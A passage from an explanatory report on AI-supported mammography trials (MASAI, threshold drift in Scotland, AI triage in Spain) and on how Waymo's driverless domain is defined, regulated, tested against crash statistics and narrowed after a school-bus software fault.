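| 10 | 7.2% | Two radiologists |
| No score | 0.7% | Two radiologists, as usual |

The AI therefore determined, without anyone's approval, which women had a second reader. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists alone decided whether to recall each woman.

The AI also had influence beyond this formal authority. Radiologists saw the score before they read the images, and at the end they could turn on marks showing suspicious spots. The researchers hoped that a low score would make readers less likely to raise false alarms and that a high score would make them more alert. They also told readers to recall the women with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Readers recalled only 38.9% of that group, so they were not simply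 following the software.

### More cancers found with less reading

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden. Only 172 opted out, and a computer assigned the other 105,934 at random after staff had taken the images. The researchers published the results in three stages.

The first stage was an interim safety analysis of 80,033 women, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarises. Its purpose was to check that detection had not fallen. Radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance, and had done 44.3% less reading. Hernström and colleagues then reported the screening results for all the women in 2025. The last stage came in January 2026, when Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity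 comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the cancers that appeared after screening:

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
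| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. The confidence interval for the increase in detection is wide, from 9% to 51%, but does not include zero.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Detecting these is called overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues stress that the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the other group, and had more of the aggressive "triple-negative" type (16 against 6). However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Screening results alone cannot show how many of the women benefited.

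### Why interval cancers are a strong test

MASAI's main outcome was the frequency of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

Counting interval cancers is less likely to mislead than measuring agreement with past readings, which omit any tumour the radiologist missed. An interval cancer is found later, often through a symptom, and a laboratory confirms it regardless of how the AI or the radiologist read the mammogram. The diagnosis also does not depend on an alert that prompted treatment, as some diagnoses of sepsis do. Because MASAI assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of hidden cancers, so a large difference in interval cancers would reflect how well each system read the images.

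Not every interval cancer results from a mistake in reading the mammogram, however. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69% of cases they saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight, probably because some of the tumours were still too small to see. Better reading by radiologists could therefore have prevented at most about a third of these interval cancers.

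Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. Overdiagnosed cancers would raise this figure, because each counts as a success, so sensitivity needs more careful interpretation than the interval cancer rate, which overdiagnosis does not improve.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round, some later, and some never. If the AI mostly helped radiologists find cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next round. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers plan to study that round. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis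 or deaths from breast cancer.

### A narrow pass on non-inferiority

The trial mainly tested whether using the AI system led to an unacceptable increase in interval cancers, not whether it reduced them. In a non-inferiority trial like this one, researchers set a margin in advance, the largest worsening they would accept in return for other benefits, such as less work. The new method passes only if the whole confidence interval is better than the margin. Failing to find a difference would not be enough, because a small trial can easily miss a real one.

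MASAI's margin was 20%. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates therefore had to have an upper confidence limit below 1.20:

1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18)

The AI system passed narrowly. If the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the upper limit would have been 1.21, according to a standard approximation that reproduces the published interval. That interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although much of the coverage reported a 12% fall. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

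The margin is also looser than it looks, because a 20% margin allows interval cancers to rise from 100 to 120. Suppose that, as in the Swiss review, only 31 of every 100 interval cancers were visible on the screening images. Visible but missed cancers would then rise from 31 to 51, or by about 65%. Such a large increase is unlikely to have happened in MASAI, since the same radiologists found many more cancers at screening, but the interval cancer result alone does not rule out a smaller one.

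### Using the result in other countries

ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* lists the limits that the researchers acknowledge. The trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and one AI product. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. A less experienced radiologist might miss more when reading alone, or might follow the scores more closely.

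The trial also did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the AI worked equally well for all groups. The participants were probably diverse, since up to 35% of the women invited had an immigrant background. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services and found no systematic gap between ethnic groups. However, only 21 women in the mixed-ethnicity group had cancer, too few to rule out a large difference.

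A country that already uses double reading has good reason to try the Swedish system, but it would have to test the scores on its own machines and with its own readers. The Swedish programme recalled only about 2% of women, while the five British services recalled 4%, so the balance between extra cancers found and extra recalls could differ. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so an AI could reduce the number of readings only by replacing that radiologist.

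MASAI gives little support for having AI read mammograms alone. Gommers told The ASCO Post, in *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, that the trial "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still read every examination. If the software had recalled every woman with a score of 10, the recall rate would have been at least 7.2% instead of 2.1%. Because a radiologist also read the low-scoring mammograms, the low rate of interval cancers reflects the radiologist's detections as well as the AI's correct scores.

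The result also comes from only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one, but the two did almost equally well on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). The newer version is probably at least as good, but a rule that sends every score of 10 to two readers would select different women with each version. Interval cancers take years to count, so developers can easily replace the version being tested before the trial ends.

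Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls it "a rather low bar to get started", since in principle a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing systems. British experience shows that choosing the right threshold, and keeping it right, can be much harder than installing the software.

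### How a scanner update changed the AI's answers

Researchers in Aberdeen ran an AI product called Mia on 55,916 mammograms that the National Health Service (NHS) in north-east Scotland had taken between 2016 and 2019. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, recommended recalling women whose examinations scored 0.1117 or more. With that threshold Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

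Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but its scores were too high for the threshold, so many healthy women scored above it. Its maker had trained and tested it on images from several manufacturers' scanners, including an older one from the company that made those used in Scotland, but had never evaluated it on the Scottish scanner model.

The maker therefore calculated a new threshold of 0.2938 for the Scottish service. When the researchers plotted the recall rate over time, they found that it jumped on four machines, on a different date for each. The information stored with the images showed that each jump followed an update of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Nobody had changed the AI, and a change in the women coming for screening could not easily explain why each jump followed an update.

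| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Women Mia would recall, by month | 8% to 13% | 24% to 39% |
| Women the first radiologist recalled, by month | 4% to 7% | 3% to 8% |
| Threshold later chosen for Mia | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

A mammography machine's software processes raw X-ray measurements into a picture, for example by adjusting contrast and sharpness. The update included several improvements that could alter the images, though the researchers did not identify which one affected Mia. Radiologists coped with the new pictures, but Mia calculates its score from the pixels. A small change repeated across every image can push nearly all the scores in the same direction. A healthy woman's mammogram that scored 0.25 before the update might score 0.40 after it, and Mia would now recall her. This is distribution shift in the inputs, because the women were no more likely to have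 cancer than before.

To correct it, the researchers gave the maker a set of past examinations that included 200 confirmed cancers, and later 35 more cancers from an updated machine. The maker then set a separate threshold for each version of the scanner software. On the remaining 45,444 examinations, Mia's recalls fell from 21,929 to 5,896. Of the 303 cancers, it found 277, down from 298, while the first radiologist had found 261. Mia's recall rate was still 13.0%, compared with 5.4% for the radiologist and a British limit of 9%, so it would have needed a person to check its recalls.

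A clinic cannot repeat this correction quickly. The Scottish service found about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so finding another 200 after an update would take about 25,000 examinations, or roughly 16 months of screening. Until then, the clinic would have to pause the AI or set the threshold from less evidence.

In Scotland the scores rose, which is easier to notice than a fall because an AI that suddenly recommends recalling a third of all women soon attracts attention. If an update lowered the scores instead, recalls would fall and the service might seem to have improved. Under the Swedish system, fewer women would then get a second reader. If the AI could clear women on its own, more women with cancer would be cleared without anyone looking at their images. A clinic can watch for both errors by counting how many examinations receive each score, which requires no follow-up. For example,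 Transpara's developers had set it to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI only 7.2% received that score.

### Resetting thresholds during a silent trial

Kelly and colleagues found a similar effect with Google's system. On stored images, it would have recalled 6.3% of women examined on an older machine and 10.9% of those examined on a newer model from the same manufacturer. The researchers then ran the system in shadow mode on 9,266 examinations at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023 to 2024, with initial thresholds set using images from about 2016.

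After about two weeks the AI was flagging far more women than the radiologists were. The researchers raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's:

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader in the same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
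| First reader in the same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Only the first service met the target. The second missed it partly because of new machines, but also because radiologists had become more selective since 2016 and the mix of women screened varied from week to week.

The researchers used recall rates to set the new thresholds because they did not yet know which women would develop cancer. Recall rates allow a quick correction, but they do not show how many cancers the higher threshold misses. Only 73 women in the silent trial had a cancer found at screening, too few to measure that number precisely. The trial exposed the problem before the AI could affect anyone, but eight weeks is too short to show whether the new thresholds would stay suitable.

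### AI as the second reader

Kelly and colleagues also used the stored images to simulate replacing the second radiologist with Google's AI. Reading time fell by 32%, while the number of cancers found rose by about 18%. The AI and the first radiologist often disagreed, so arbitration by further readers increased by 60%.

The gain depends on what those further readers do. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a study in which 22 human readers assessed 8,732 such cases from a sample of 50,000 NHS patients. With AI as the second reader, the final decisions were non-inferior to those of two radiologists, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrating readers corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also dismissed some of its correct warnings, in women whose cancers were found later, either between screening rounds or at the next one.

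*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes GEMINI, a study that tested AI during live screening of 10,889 women, also in one region of the UK. All the women had routine double reading, and radiologists looked again whenever the AI recommended a recall and the routine readers did not. This extra check found 11 more cancers. The researchers then modelled 17 ways of using the AI. Their main one would have found 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% less work and about the same number of recalls. Some of the other 16 did better, but when many options are tested on the same women, the best one is likely to perform less well in practice.

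Results from routine use are also encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 examinations with AI, while readers' workload fell by a third. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomised women, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement. Randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that a British trial, EDITH, will compare several AI products at 30 sites.

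### Clearing women with no reader

In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could replace both readers for low-risk women in Córdoba, Spain. They used the same version of Transpara as MASAI but gave it more authority. Transpara declared examinations scoring 1 to 7 normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers compared this strategy with ordinary double reading of the same 31,301 women.

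The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading. Radiologists did 63.6% less reading because the AI cleared 19,917 examinations. But recalls rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The whole interval lies above the 5% margin given in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, so the AI strategy clearly failed the test for recalls.

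Eleven of the women whom the AI cleared, or about one in 1,800, had a cancer that ordinary double reading found. Nine of the 11 had been examined with tomosynthesis, which builds a nearly three-dimensional image, although fewer than half of all the women had been. Eleven cases are too few to establish that the AI is less safe with tomosynthesis, but a clinic that uses tomosynthesis should check this before letting the AI clear anyone.

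The true number of missed cancers is probably higher than 11, because the count leaves out tumours that the radiologists also missed. The trial also could not compare interval cancers, because every woman had both kinds of reading and a cancer detected by either one could not appear later as an interval cancer. This design protected the women, but it did not show what would happen if nobody read the 19,917 examinations. That matters for products such as Vara's, which can close breast screening cases alone.

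The AI strategy found all its extra cancers in examinations that two radiologists had read with the AI's help, because the AI cleared the other examinations without a recall. A clinic could therefore have a radiologist read the low-risk examinations, as MASAI did, and still find those extra cancers. This would save less work, but the radiologist would have a chance to catch the 11 cancers in the examinations that the AI cleared.

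## Waymo: how a driving domain is defined, tested and widened

A car in traffic has to act at once, whereas screening software that is unsure about a mammogram can leave it for a radiologist to read the next day. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel to correct a mistake. The car decides alone, which is the highest level of automation authority. Anyone can now hail a Waymo taxi in more than ten American cities. The company and its regulators control the risk mainly by limiting where and when the cars may drive, and they have widened those limits in steps.

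### What an operational design domain contains

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard on driving automation from the engineering society SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the standard's wording to define an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day, traffic or road type. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a very narrow ODD, for a vehicle that drives itself only inside a fixed area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

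Waymo's is far wider. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, which the company filed with a Californian regulator, sets these limits:

| Condition | Where the cars may drive without a driver |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
| Speeds | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice on the road |
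| Time | Day and night |
| Area | The parts of Northern and Southern California marked on a map |
| Vehicles | The Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai, a newer electric model |

The FDA took each limit on the IDx-DR eye-screening system from the conditions of a trial, whereas an ODD lists the conditions a system is designed to handle. SAE International's *J3016 201806* (2018) likewise assigns a system's level of automation by what its makers designed it to do, which may differ from how it performs. The entry for fog therefore means that Waymo built the car to cope with fog. It doesn't show how many miles the company has tested in fog or how well the car drove.

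The filed ODD is an outer limit, and the cars may drive in much less of it on a given day. Waymo can restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather, and can lift those restrictions later. Much of the decision about the cars' authority therefore rests with the company.

### Reaching a safe state without a driver

An ODD is useful only if the car keeps to it. Guidance from the University of York lists three things to demonstrate: the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It can do the last by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition, but a driverless taxi has only the second option.

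California's regulations define a minimal risk condition as a low-risk state that the vehicle enters when its driving system fails, or when a human driver does not take over on request. The vehicle usually pulls over and stops. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), its cars can also do this when they meet conditions outside their current limits. The car picks a place to stop by combining a detailed map with what its sensors detect, such as a free stretch of kerb.

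This is a form of abstention, but it is harder than in medicine. When an eye-screening program rejects a blurred photograph, the patient is in no immediate danger. A car that stops is still on the road, and stopping in a bad place can be more dangerous than driving on. Some limits are also harder to detect. The car can check its position against the edge of a map, but it has to determine when patches of snow have become widespread using sensors that the snow may be covering.

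When a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. One stopped taxi on a quiet street is a small risk, but hundreds stopped at once can block fire engines. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this risk, because it arises when many cars running similar software meet the same problem at the same time.

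Waymo's cars can request help from a remote assistant in confusing situations. The assistant gives information and suggestions, such as a way around an obstruction, while the car keeps driving itself. This works as long as few cars need help at the same time.

California has since tightened the rules on stopping. Manufacturers must describe how a car reaches a minimal risk condition and how it comes to a controlled stop if its driving system has failed too badly to reach one. They must report every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Since July 2026 they have also had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

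### Waymo's own test of readiness

Before it releases an important software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle, Waymo checks for "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in the industry's standards. The phrase accepts that some risk will remain, so someone has to decide how much is reasonable. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, all from Waymo, set out twelve criteria that the company uses. They fall into three groups:

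| Group | Criteria | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether engineers have found and reduced the hazards from faults, attacks and unmet requirements |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users; high-severity situations | How the car is likely to drive, from road tests, simulation and earlier releases |
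| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Whether staff have resolved reported faults and can respond to new ones |

Two of the driving criteria compare the car with people. For collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out, and compares its car's performance with that of a modelled driver who is sober and attentive. This standard is stricter than average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. For predicted collision risk, the company estimates crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with human rates. The estimates include simulated outcomes of near misses because real crashes are too rare to judge a new release by.

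Impeded progress covers unnecessary stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve. It is a useful check on the other criteria, because a car could avoid many collisions by stopping whenever it was unsure.

Staff responsible for each method report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board decides whether to approve the release and on what terms. It can exclude a condition such as dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the miles between cities, or send the software to only part of the fleet at first. Such a monitored rollout limits the harm if the predictions turn out wrong.

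The twelve criteria produce a prediction that only driving after launch can test, and Waymo uses its crash record to test it. Waymo states on its safety data page that this record does not establish whether the cars are safe enough to release. The readiness review determines that, and the company argues that good results so far give confidence in the review when Waymo enters a new area. The argument would be stronger if outsiders could compare each release's predicted crash rate with its measured one. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, and no fixed rule combines the twelve results into a decision, so readers can see what Waymo examines but not what would make a release fail. They do report that a single event has blocked a whole deployment in the past.

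Waymo also designed this test, runs it and judges the result. The team that documents and challenges the process is separate from the people who run it, but also works for Waymo. The IDx-DR trial had more outside control, from the FDA and an independent firm. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* notes that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready, so an outside examiner would have no agreed standard to apply.

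### California's three stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives permission in stages. A company first tests with a trained driver at the wheel, then without one, and then applies for a deployment permit, which allows it to offer paid rides to the public. In June 2026, the California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six with a permit for driverless testing.

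California set no minimum test mileage until 2026. Under rules adopted on 28 April that year, a manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage before moving to the next, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For vehicles over 10,000 pounds, the requirement is 500,000 miles, including 100,000 in California.

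The 50,000 miles required for a light vehicle are weak evidence of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities are involved in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A car three times as dangerous would still have a better than even chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The requirement can expose a very bad system and gives engineers time to find common faults. Most of the evidence has to come from the safety case, which the new rules also require. This is the manufacturer's structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

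The 2026 rules also let the DMV reduce a company's authority by degrees, by cutting the size of its fleet or restricting the areas, roads, hours or weather in which it can operate. Previously the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act. When cars from Waymo's rival Cruise blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then moved off again, dragging the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again.

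A robotaxi company needs approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's new rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

### From a larger map to actual rides

Waymo has held a deployment permit since September 2021, so it widens its domain by having that permit amended. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that Waymo had previously been restricted to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles. The new area covers the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. The same amendment added the Ojai vehicle to the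 permit.

After the approval, Waymo asked the CPUC in January 2026 to accept an updated passenger safety plan for the new areas and the new vehicle. It had hoped to carry its first riders in San Diego by mid-2026, but in July it announced that driverless cars would soon start there, at first for employees only.

Freeways followed a similar path. The DMV approved an ODD that included them in March 2025, and the CPUC accepted the matching safety plan in May. Waymo opened freeways to public riders later that year but has since had to restrict that access. Its plans for Dallas, where it answers to other regulators, show the order in which the company itself chooses to expand. In August 2026, anyone in the city could hail a Waymo taxi on ordinary streets, while the company was about to begin driverless freeway tests, which it called the final step before public freeway rides.

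In both cases legal permission came well before use, and Waymo decided how quickly to move from one to the other. A gradual start is sensible because problems then affect fewer people. But the size of the approved area does not measure how much evidence there is. On the day of the November approval, Waymo had no record of public driverless service in San Diego or Sacramento.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

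By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company compares their crashes on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways, with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
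| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Crash rates differ greatly from place to place, so Waymo's researchers build their benchmark from local data rather than a national average. They start with police records and traffic counts from the counties where the taxis operate, keep only passenger vehicles on the relevant types of road, and weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives three quarters of its miles downtown, the benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles. Human drivers who drive only a quarter of their miles downtown would average 3.

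The researchers also count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. American crashes involve an average of 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are by the measure applied to Waymo.

In its injury comparison, Waymo raises the human crash rate because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This national estimate may not fit each city, but without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison for serious injuries uses no such correction. The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have been in about 58. Three is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is at least about 85%.

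Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages, even though crashes are more frequent late at night. Some of the human drivers were drunk or drove old cars with fewer safety features. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the effect of vehicle age by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

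The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, almost half of its total, where human drivers would have had 169. The counts ignore fault, so many of the rear-end crashes may have been a person driving into a taxi, but unexpected braking can contribute to such a crash. California now requires companies to report hard braking during tests.

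### How many miles it takes to rule out more deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much. They used the exact form of the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than F deaths per mile, it must drive this many miles without one:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

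American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With F = 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Stronger claims need much more driving:

| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
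| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row is for a study designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before release. They recommended simulation, pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

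Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the first figure, 275 million. The fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it probably passed that figure in July 2026. But 275 million miles are enough only if nobody has died. The California State Assembly's paper counts two deaths in crashes that autonomous vehicle companies have reported since 2021, without naming the companies or saying who was at fault. The same calculation requires 435 million miles if there has been one death and 578 million if there have been two. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, 271.3 million miles would result in about three deaths, so a total of zero, one or two would not yet clearly distinguish Waymo from an average driver. Waymo publishes no rate for deaths alone because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

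The benchmark of 1.09 is also only roughly comparable. It covers motorcycles, lorries and every kind of road in the country, while Waymo drives passenger cars mostly in cities. Kalra and Paddock used it for vehicles that could drive anywhere, and advised a different benchmark for more limited ones.

Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many of the kinds of deaths that human drivers cause, but reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only a computer would cause.

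### Why the miles cannot simply be pooled

The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Waymo's total combines miles driven with many software releases, in several cities and on different streets, so miles from one setting are only partial evidence of the risk in another.

Software is the hardest case. Suppose that a fleet drives 250 million miles on older releases and 20 million on a new one, all without a death. The new release's 20 million miles alone rule out only a rate above 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Adding the older miles makes the record look close to proof, but those miles could not reveal a rare and deadly fault that the update introduced.

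Waymo replies that pooling is normal in vehicle safety research. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, often combine data from several manufacturers. Waymo adds that recent miles make up most of its total because the fleet has grown. This is a fair defence of the claim that its cars have so far crashed less often than human drivers. It doesn't establish whether the next release is safe, which Waymo judges through its readiness review.

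Miles driven on earlier releases still have some value, since a new release usually keeps much of what worked before. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher describes calculations that assume "invariance of everything" as a best case. They are useful for exposing claims that would be too optimistic even then. The researcher and colleagues prefer to ask how much a period of driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. That approach gives credit for careful design, but the answer depends on how much confidence the engineers can justify before the driving starts.

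Cities also differ, as the rates of injury crashes per million miles show:

| City | Miles driven | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

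Waymo did better than human drivers in all five cities, which is good evidence that its performance carries over between cities. The size of the benefit depends mostly on how often people crash in each city. An official in Los Angeles who relied on the pooled figure of 82% would overestimate the benefit there.

Waymo also has less evidence on the worst crashes in its newer cities. It reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it has had none there in 8.6 million miles. Its true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. The comparison excludes Houston, Dallas and Nashville, where Waymo already carries the public.

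The evidence has larger gaps for road type and weather. The crash comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. This matters because a mistake that causes minor damage at 25 miles per hour can kill someone at 65. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence about winter driving in Denver, where Waymo was preparing a driverless service in July 2026.

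Outside experts have mostly commented on the data's limits and openness. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised the company for publishing its crashes and mileage because this lets others do their own research, but he did not endorse a particular figure. Journals have peer-reviewed the main methods, but the studies that Waymo cites for its crash record come from its own researchers or from Swiss Re working with them, though anyone can recount the crashes from the public files. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that self-driving vehicles should have to meet "a higher standard" than they do now before they are widely used.

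## Waymo in 2025 and 2026: how the driving domain was narrowed

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars mishandled stopped school buses, traffic lights without power, a flooded road and closed freeway lanes. These failures all occurred on roads and in weather that Waymo had approved for driverless operation. Waymo or a regulator responded by changing the software, narrowing the driving domain, or both.

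The most detailed accounts are the recall reports that Waymo files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it carries out these recalls by updating the software or restricting where the cars may drive, without sending them to a garage. Each report covers every car that ran the faulty software, so a handful of incidents can lead to a recall of thousands of vehicles.

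### School buses: a fault that arrived with an update

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and to stay stopped until its signals are off. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces this to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and as a result it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

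The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so no amount of driving on earlier releases could have revealed it. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations but had hit nobody.

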